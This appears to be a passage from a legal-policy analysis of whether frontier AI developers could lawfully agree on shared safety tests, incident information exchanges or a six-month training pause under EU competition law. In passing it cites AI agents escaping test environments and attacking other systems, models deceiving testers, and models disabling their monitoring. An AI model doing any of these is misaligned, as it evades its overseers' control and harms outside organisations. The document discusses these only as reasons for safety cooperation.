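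The benefits of some cooperation on AI safety are easier to measure. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic formed a consortium that uses its Claude Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. Singh, who is critical of the project, mentions that the model identified thousands of security vulnerabilities. Engineers can count the flaws they fix, and economists can estimate what attacks on them would have cost. AI safety agreements therefore differ from sustainability agreements mainly when they aim to prevent an unprecedented disaster. This is a problem for developers, because preventing rare and extreme harm is also their best reason for acting together.

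### Who pays and who gains

AI companies' customers would bear at least part of the cost of a slowdown. The *Buist* plaintiffs emphasise this, and Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) describes their claim as alleging an illegal pact to shortchange paying customers. Under the fair share condition, it therefore matters whether these customers also gain from greater safety.

AI developers are better placed than many companies with a sustainability agreement to show that their own customers benefit. Someone in Europe who buys a shirt does not benefit personally when a garment worker abroad earns more, but AI subscribers depend on the internet like everyone else, so they benefit when it is protected. The Dutch coal plan would also have benefited the power companies' own customers.

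Even if customers are among the people who benefit from an agreement, they may not gain enough to make up for what they lose. Suppose a new model would be worth €5 a month more to a subscriber than the current one, at the same price. An agreement that delays it by six months costs the subscriber €30. If an attack on the internet would cause €300 billion of damage, spread evenly over a billion people, each would lose €300. The subscriber then breaks even only if the agreement reduces the probability of the attack by 10 percentage points, because 10% of €300 is €30. If the damage were ten times as large, a reduction of 1 percentage point would be enough.

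If a disaster would be terrible enough, even a tiny reduction in its probability would fully compensate customers, without counting the benefit to anyone else. Carbon agreements rarely compensate customers fully, because each buyer's share of the climate benefit is so small. So the fair share condition is, in principle, less of an obstacle for AI safety than for living wages or climate change. In practice, the developers would still have to prove the probabilities.

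### What the companies restrict

Paint makers who give up a solvent can still compete on everything else. AI developers who agree on a maximum pace would restrict how quickly their models become more capable, which is one of the main things they compete on. Constantin describes the agreement alleged in the *Buist* complaint as restraining "product improvement".

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Yildirim reports that some legal experts think an industry-wide pause could count as a restriction of output. EU law raises a similar concern because Article 101(1) expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development.

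The closest sustainability cases are discouraging for AI developers. The Dutch coal plan also reduced what companies supplied, and it failed competition review. The German carmakers' cartel also held back technical development, but it held back the cleaner technology itself, whereas AI developers would hold back capability to make room for safety. Outsiders could find this difference in purpose hard to verify, because much research makes a model both safer and more useful.

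Amodei would object that pacing is not a halt. Developers would take the time they need to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm that the models are safe. If each company decides for itself when a model is ready, using a common test, the agreement looks much more like an ordinary safety standard, and a slower pace would be a side effect. But if the companies agree on dates, on the amount of computing power or on how capable their next models may be, they restrict innovation directly.

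Other kinds of cooperation closely resemble sustainability agreements. Developers who share information about dangerous incidents are like the clothing companies that keep a joint database of suppliers, and developers who all admit evaluators are like companies that adopt a certified label. Neither kind of cooperation stops a developer from releasing a better model than its rivals. Lehane's comparison with airlines works for these cases but not for an agreement on pace, because airlines exchange information about accidents and do not agree to fly fewer planes.

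### Incentives to exclude rivals

Critics of sustainability agreements worry about greenwashing, while critics of the AI proposals worry more that the leading developers will use safety to keep challengers behind. In comments to Loeve and colleagues, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, described the proposal as "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

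Challengers worry that a shared slowdown would prolong the leader's advantage. If a developer is 12 months behind the leader and both work at half their usual speed, the challenger needs 24 months to reach the leader's current position. The leader then has the better product for twice as long and can charge for it.

If only the leader slows down, however, the challenger gains half a month of progress on the leader every month and closes the gap in 24 months. According to a post written on Anthropic's behalf and archived by The Code, the company tries to propose rules of this kind, which slow the most advanced developers and give smaller ones an advantage. The post cites SB 53, a Californian AI law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

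This answer is stronger than the critics allow, but it does not solve the problem. Ben Brooks of the German company Black Forest Labs argued that arbitrary thresholds would discourage open innovation at or near the frontier, which challengers must reach to compete with the leaders. Leaders that exempt everyone else would also lose the protection from competitors that they wanted from an agreement, so they have good commercial reasons to extend the limits to challengers eventually.

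An AI safety agreement can exclude rivals even if it does not limit the pace of development. Singh warns that Project Glasswing could become a front for an illegal cartel, because the consortium is exclusive and its members work with a powerful model, and wants regulators to oversee it. Sustainability standards can exclude rivals too, which is why the soft safe harbour requires open participation and access for everyone. But a small AI developer that is not allowed to catch up for a year cannot recover that time, while a small paint maker can usually buy a substitute for a solvent it can no longer use.

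The critics have their own interests. Mistral sells competing models and would gain if only its American rivals slowed down. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the industry's change of attitude responsible and not self-interested, although Microsoft had not publicly accepted Amodei's proposal. Motives are a poor guide to whether an agreement would harm competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants AI development to accelerate but endorsed the independent evaluators.

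## How would three AI safety agreements fare under EU law?

A shared standard for safety tests would probably be lawful. An exchange of information about dangerous incidents probably would be too, as long as the developers leave out their plans for future models. A six-month joint pause on training would probably break Article 101(1), and the developers would struggle to prove that it qualifies for the exemption.

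These rules apply to American developers too. Hua and Belfield explain that EU competition law can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. They hope that careful design avoids serious problems. That is reasonable for tests and incident reports, but careful drafting can do little to reduce the legal problems with a pause.

Suppose five developers make 80% of EU sales of the most capable AI models. They consider three agreements:

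1. A testing standard. Before releasing a model, each developer runs the same tests, for example on whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Outside evaluators check the results, and the developers publish them.
2. An information exchange. A developer that discovers a serious incident or a dangerous capability warns the other four within three days.
3. A pause. For six months, none of the five starts a training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations.

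| Route | Testing standard | Information exchange | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction of competition | Yes, if open and voluntary | Yes for incidents, no for future plans | No |
| Compliance with binding law | Partly | Partly | No |
| *Wouters*, as supporters read it | Probably | Probably, with a neutral go-between | Only if it is not a restriction by object |
| *Wouters*, as the Commission reads it | No | No | No |
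| Ancillary restraint | Only for supporting clauses | If joint testing needs it | No |
| Soft safe harbour by analogy | Possibly | Only as part of a standard | No |
| Exemption | Probably | Probably | Possible, but very hard to prove |

### What the AI Act can contribute

Climate law gave companies official targets that helped justify their agreements, and binding rules they could agree to follow. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the EU's AI Act of 2024 and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

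| Duty | What the Act and the code settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether to warn competitors |
| Test models | Four dangers to examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | The pass mark |
| Protect models against theft | The general aim and many example measures | How much security is enough |
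| Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | That each developer must decide this before proceeding | What counts as acceptable |
| Limit the pace of development | Nothing | Everything |

Incident reporting is the most precise of these duties, followed by testing. Developers who make an agreement on either can cite a public standard that they did not invent. But the code is voluntary, so its deadlines carry less weight than a climate target in legislation.

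The duty to keep risks acceptable comes closest to supporting a pause. A developer that has signed the code has promised not to proceed if it finds a risk unacceptable. But each developer decides which risks are unacceptable, so the promise gives five developers no common threshold or date. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Exceeding that figure is legal and triggers the duties on testing and reporting, whereas exceeding an emissions cap is illegal.

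The rules are also still changing. In June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to amendments that streamline some of them, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it does not, the developers cannot say that they are merely enforcing the Act, but they can argue more convincingly that an agreement is indispensable, since the Commission accepts agreements on problems that regulation leaves unsolved.

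The Commission's exception for agreements to comply with binding law covers international treaties, but the AI Act is not a treaty. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024, but it sets out general principles on human rights and democracy and contains nothing as precise as a ban on child labour. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 Brussels was hoping for a global deal on AI after the US midterm elections. A treaty with exact limits on training could change the outcome for a pause, but until one exists, developers have to rely on the other routes.

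### A shared testing standard

The developers could most easily defend the testing standard under the general chapter on standards in the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines. Under that chapter, a standard generally does not restrict competition if all competitors can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the result on fair terms. The Commission sets no market share limit here, so the developers' 80% share does not disqualify the standard.

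In one of the Commission's examples, which is quite close to AI safety, food manufacturers with 70% of national sales recommend maximum fat levels for processed food. A public campaign makes it likely that the whole industry will follow. The Commission still considers a restriction of competition unlikely, because the manufacturers continue to compete on price, taste and other features, and may even begin to compete to use the least fat. AI developers who publish comparable test results might likewise begin to compete on safety. That would fit the EU antitrust chief's view, reported by Law360, that competition reduces the risks of AI.

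Three of the developers could write a first version alone. The Commission allows a small group to start the work to save time, as long as all competitors can join in at the major stages.

The standard's details could still cause problems, especially for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the standard requires developers to monitor how customers use their models, no open-weight model can pass, even a harmless one. In one of the Commission's examples, established companies draft a safety standard, without objective justification, so that a newcomer's equally good product cannot comply. The Commission concludes that this probably restricts competition and is unlikely to qualify for the exemption. The five developers might have a justification, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But they would do better to specify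 the result a model must achieve and let each company choose its method.

The choice of evaluators needs similar care, because giving one organisation the exclusive right to test models can restrict competition. The European Commission accepts such exclusivity for a limited period, for instance to let the organisation recover high start-up costs, and expects the organisation to charge a reasonable fee.

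The developers must also remain free to exceed the standard and to advertise that they do. In 2025 the Commission fined carmakers and their industry association around €458 million over the recycling of old cars, as De Brauw's *Antitrust and ESG* (2025) explains. One complaint was that they had agreed not to promote information about recycling, which reduced the pressure on each of them to go beyond the law. AI developers who agreed not to advertise that their safety results were better than their rivals' would take the same risk.

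So far nobody has to comply with the standard, which limits its value, because developers who worry about a race want to know that their rivals will not release a model that has failed. Suppose the five promise to release only models that reach a common pass mark. Their agreement would no longer meet the conditions listed in the general chapter. The Commission warns that the risk to competition increases significantly if members may sell only products that meet the standard, and that this can sometimes be a restriction by object.

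An agreement that only repeated the Act's duty to test would not remove any competition that the law protects. But the Act sets no pass mark, so the developers cannot present the one they agreed on as compliance with the law.

Supporters of the *Wouters* route would say that the pass mark has a legitimate aim. Under Article 168 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, all EU policies must ensure a high level of protection for human health. This duty is much like the duty to integrate environmental protection, on which Monti built his argument, and it covers deaths from a biological weapon. The restriction is also inherent in the aim, because a pass mark works only if companies hold back the models that fail. The developers would be safest adopting the pass mark through an association, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in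 2023. They would also have to show that no milder measure, such as publishing the failures, would work equally well. On the Commission's reading, these arguments are irrelevant, and the developers must turn to the exemption.

The ancillary restraints doctrine covers only supporting clauses. These could include a requirement that evaluators who see a model before its release keep its design secret, because no developer would otherwise give them access. The doctrine does not cover a pass mark, because evaluators can test models without one.

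The soft safe harbour is more useful here than the general list because it lets participants bind themselves to a standard. It was written for sustainability agreements, but the Commission counts more resilient infrastructure among their benefits, and a standard that stops AI agents from attacking computer networks arguably provides that. Because the developers have 80% of the market, they would have to show that the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. If the tests cost €30 million for a model that earns €3 billion, they take up 1% of its revenue, which should be acceptable. Quality is harder to judge, because some customers may regard a model that refuses certain chemistry questions as a worse product.

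If the developers need the exemption, they have a reasonable case. Customers get safer models and can compare them, and the developers still compete on price and ability. The Commission says that making a standard obligatory for a whole industry is in principle not indispensable. The five developers should therefore bind only themselves, and not pressure cloud companies or customers to avoid other developers' models.

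### An exchange of information

The European Commission considers that non-confidential technical matters that concern a whole industry, including health and safety, are generally not commercially sensitive. A developer can therefore tell its competitors how an agent got out of its test environment and how engineers stopped it.

A warning about a dangerous capability is a harder case, because it may also reveal information about a future product. If a developer reports that its unreleased model can find and exploit software flaws without human help, the other four learn what the model will be good at and roughly how far along it is. The Commission treats exchanging information about future product characteristics that matter to consumers as a possible restriction by object, citing its decision against the German carmakers.

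| What a developer shares | Risk under Article 101(1) |
|---|---|
| The cause of an incident with a released model, and the repair | Low |
| A general method for detecting that a model deceives its testers | Low |
| A dangerous capability of an unreleased model | High if it goes directly to competitors |
| The date or size of the next training run | High, possibly a restriction by object |

The obvious solution is a trustee, an independent body that collects the reports and passes on only what others need to protect themselves. It could warn that models trained in a certain way sometimes disable their monitoring, and provide a test for this behaviour, without naming the model or its developer. Companies can also appoint a "clean team" of employees who have no part in commercial decisions and must keep what they learn confidential.

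Neither method is perfect in an industry with so few leading companies. With only five possible senders, the other four may guess who sent a warning. The European Commission notes that sharing information in a concentrated market can reveal individual companies' strategies. A developer that only receives information is also at risk, because the law presumes that a company which receives sensitive information and stays in the market will use it, unless the company publicly objects or reports the exchange.

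Smaller developers should have access too. The Commission worries about databases that cover most of a market but are closed to some competitors. AI safety adds another reason to open them, because a developer that never hears about a dangerous flaw may repeat it.

The AI Act supports only part of the exchange. It requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to each other, and the Commission says that Article 101 still applies when the law merely encourages companies to share information. But reporting to an authority is not an agreement between competitors. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, then issued its own warning, the five would hardly need an exchange for the incidents the Act covers. They would still need one to share the discovery of a dangerous capability that has not yet caused harm.

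For that remaining part, supporters could rely on *Wouters* if the exchange is at most a restriction by effect. A warning has to contain information, so some disclosure is inherent in the aim. The necessity test would probably require developers to share the information through a trustee, because direct contact between product teams reveals more and protects the public no better. The exchange could also count as an ancillary restraint if the developers ran a joint testing programme that was impossible without it. The soft safe harbour adds little, since it allows developers to exchange only the sensitive information that a standard objectively requires.

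A well-designed exchange should also be able to qualify for the exemption, because customers benefit when developers repair flaws sooner and the exchange does them almost no harm. No legal route protects developers who use safety meetings to discuss when they will release their next models.

### A six-month pause

The pause restricts competition because it limits technical development and investment. The outcome depends largely on whether it is a restriction by object, since *Wouters* would not apply if it were.

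The closest precedent is *BIDS* (2008), in which Irish beef processors had too many slaughterhouses and planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter. The European Court of Justice held that this restricted competition by object, even though the processors wanted to end a crisis in their industry. An opponent of the pause would argue that AI developers also propose to use less of their capacity, for a reason they consider good.

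The developers could argue that they would go on selling their existing models, could improve them with smaller training runs, and would end the pause after six months. The courts also interpret restrictions by object strictly. The European Commission explains that the label should rest on reliable experience with similar agreements or on features that show an agreement is particularly harmful, and nobody has experience of a joint pause in AI. However, a court would more likely than not call the pause a restriction by object, because it stops the five developers from doing what they compete on hardest and together they have most of the market.

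If a court disagreed, supporters of *Wouters* could argue that the aim is legitimate and that delay is inherent in gaining time for safety work. They would still have to explain why the pause must last six months rather than three, and why it should stop every large training run when only some may be dangerous. A pause that ends for each model once it passes agreed tests would be easier to defend.

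The main alternative to a pause is to let developers train whatever they like and test the models before release. The best argument against this is that in 2026 agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. A check before release comes too late if a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. However, this is also a good argument for stricter containment during training and testing, which would be a milder measure than a pause.

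The other routes outside the exemption fail more clearly. A joint research programme on safety could continue while the developers trained new models, so the pause is not an ancillary restraint. The soft safe harbour does not cover agreements that limit output, and no binding law requires a pause.

Encouragement from politicians does not change this. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) includes a plan to bring the main developers together and discuss how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, report that the invitation is meant for leading American companies. During the mad cow crisis, French farmers and slaughterhouses agreed on minimum beef prices with the agriculture minister's encouragement, and the Commission still fined their federations in 2003.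 Developers would be safe, however, if a government ordered them to pause.

Developers can also slow down separately. Competition law allows a company to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. If one developer postpones a training run and the others independently decide to do the same, there is no agreement. However, the European Commission advises companies to avoid public statements about strategic steps that depend on their competitors' actions, so "We are postponing our next training run" is much safer than "We will postpone our next training run if our competitors do the same."

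### Would users receive a fair share?

The developers could still try to justify the pause under the exemption. The last of its four conditions may be the easiest. The Commission accepts an agreement that eliminates competition for a limited time, provided that this does not affect how competition develops afterwards. Fair share is much harder. The pause meets this condition if

s × Δp × L ≥ C

Here C is what the pause costs users, and L is the loss a disaster would cause. Δp is the amount by which the pause reduces the probability of that disaster, and s is the share of the benefit that goes to users.

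The following figures are purely illustrative. Let C be €10 billion, which is about what 330 million subscribers would lose at €30 each. Let L be €1,000 billion and s be 0.5, so that users receive half the benefit. The pause then has to reduce the risk by

Δp = 10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

If the benefit to all of society counts, s is 1 and a reduction of 1 percentage point is enough. The result depends much more on the size of the disaster:

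| Loss from a disaster (L) | Required reduction, users only (s = 0.5) | Required reduction, all of society (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| €100 billion | 20 points | 10 points |
| €1,000 billion | 2 points | 1 point |
| €10,000 billion | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

The dispute over collective benefits therefore matters less here than it did for carbon or living wages. In this example, counting everyone instead of only users halves the required reduction, but reasonable people could disagree about L by a factor of a hundred.

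Even that advantage may disappear once the calculation includes the delay's harm to people who do not use AI. If those losses come to another €10 billion, the required reduction goes back up to 2 points.

The Commission also expects companies to discount future benefits. If the disaster would happen in five years, a discount rate of 4% a year reduces its present value from €1,000 billion to about €822 billion. The pause must then reduce the risk by 2.4 points instead of 2.

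If the probability of the disaster is 1% without a pause, a pause cannot reduce it by 2 percentage points, and even on the wider count it would have to eliminate the risk.

### Why the reduction in risk is so hard to prove

The European Commission wants benefits to be objective, concrete and verifiable. Paint makers can measure the solvent in a river before and after their agreement, but nobody can measure a probability that way. Suppose a pause would cut the true risk from 4% to 2%. The developers want to pause only once, but researchers would need to observe roughly 1,100 comparable periods with a pause and 1,100 without to detect the difference with ordinary statistical confidence.

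They would have to rely on forecasts, which depend on what everyone does with the six months. The five might use the time for safety research. They might also keep buying chips and improving their methods, then train faster when the pause ends, which would delay the danger only slightly. Developers outside the agreement could catch up and might be less careful. If the EU's antitrust chief is right that competition reduces risk, Δp could be negative.

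The companies that want permission also hold much of the relevant evidence. They know what their unreleased models can do, but a court may suspect them of exaggerating the danger to protect their position, or playing it down to protect their reputation.

Where good figures are unavailable, the Commission will consider other evidence if it shows a clearly identifiable, more than marginal benefit to consumers. It gives particular weight to reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations. If the AI Office reported that a particular training method was dangerous and that researchers needed about six months to make it safe, the developers would have much better evidence than their own estimates. The report would support a narrow pause on that method more strongly than a pause on all training above 10²⁷ calculations. But if the AI Office were that certain, the obvious question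 would be why it did not act itself.

### Can developers get permission in advance?

The general chapter on standards covers voluntary AI tests, so Constantin is wrong to claim that the EU has a safe harbour only for sustainability standards. The claim that Europe has no antitrust waiver to grant is nearly right, since companies can no longer apply for an individual exemption.

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission, on its own initiative and in the public interest, to declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. It can do so if the agreement does not restrict competition or if it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). Such a declaration would give developers much of the certainty they want from a waiver, but it would not release them from the law, since the Commission would have to find that they comply with it. The Commission made no such declarations in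 the first twenty years of the regulation.

The EU also still exempts whole categories of agreements. One of these block exemptions covers joint research and development, and could help developers who create new safety tests together. It normally applies to competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, so five developers with 80% of the market would not qualify, but several small ones might.

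The most practical option is to ask the Commission for informal guidance, which it gives on new or unresolved questions. De Brauw notes that the Commission decides whether to answer based on its own priorities. A guidance letter does not bind the courts, but the Commission does not normally fine companies for relying on one in good faith. The testing standard and the information exchange both seem suitable, because they are new, concrete and important to the EU. The safeguards in the letter to the port operators, who had to limit the information they exchanged, would be easy to apply here.

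The Commission can respond quickly. In April 2020, within weeks of the pandemic reaching Europe, it sent the association Medicines for Europe a letter supporting cooperation to prevent shortages of hospital medicines. AI developers could cite this letter if they needed an urgent answer about a dangerous flaw. The letter is weaker support for a pause, since the drug makers wanted to increase output rather than restrict it.

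A national competition authority can offer less, because it may decide that it has no reason to act but cannot formally declare under Regulation 1/2003 that an agreement complies with Article 101. ACM's policy of not pursuing certain agreements covers only sustainability agreements, and the most generous part of it applies only to those with an environmental goal.

EU lawmakers have given farmers a better procedure. Farmers can ask the Commission for an opinion on a sustainability agreement and must receive it within four months. In its first such opinion, according to De Brauw, the Commission approved a plan by French producers of organic and other environmentally certified wine to set indicative prices with their buyers. The prices would cover production costs plus a profit of up to 20%. Ordinary competitors could hardly get approval for that. Lawmakers could create a similar procedure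 for AI safety, with its own deadline and conditions, but they have not done so.

Even if EU law allowed an agreement, developers could still face antitrust action in the United States. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of US antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint testing and information sharing that would clearly be beneficial. Support from a public body may not protect them either. Several truck manufacturers had agreed with California's air quality regulator to limit emissions and move to electric vehicles. In August 2025, after an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission, they had to end the partnership and promise to avoid similar ones.
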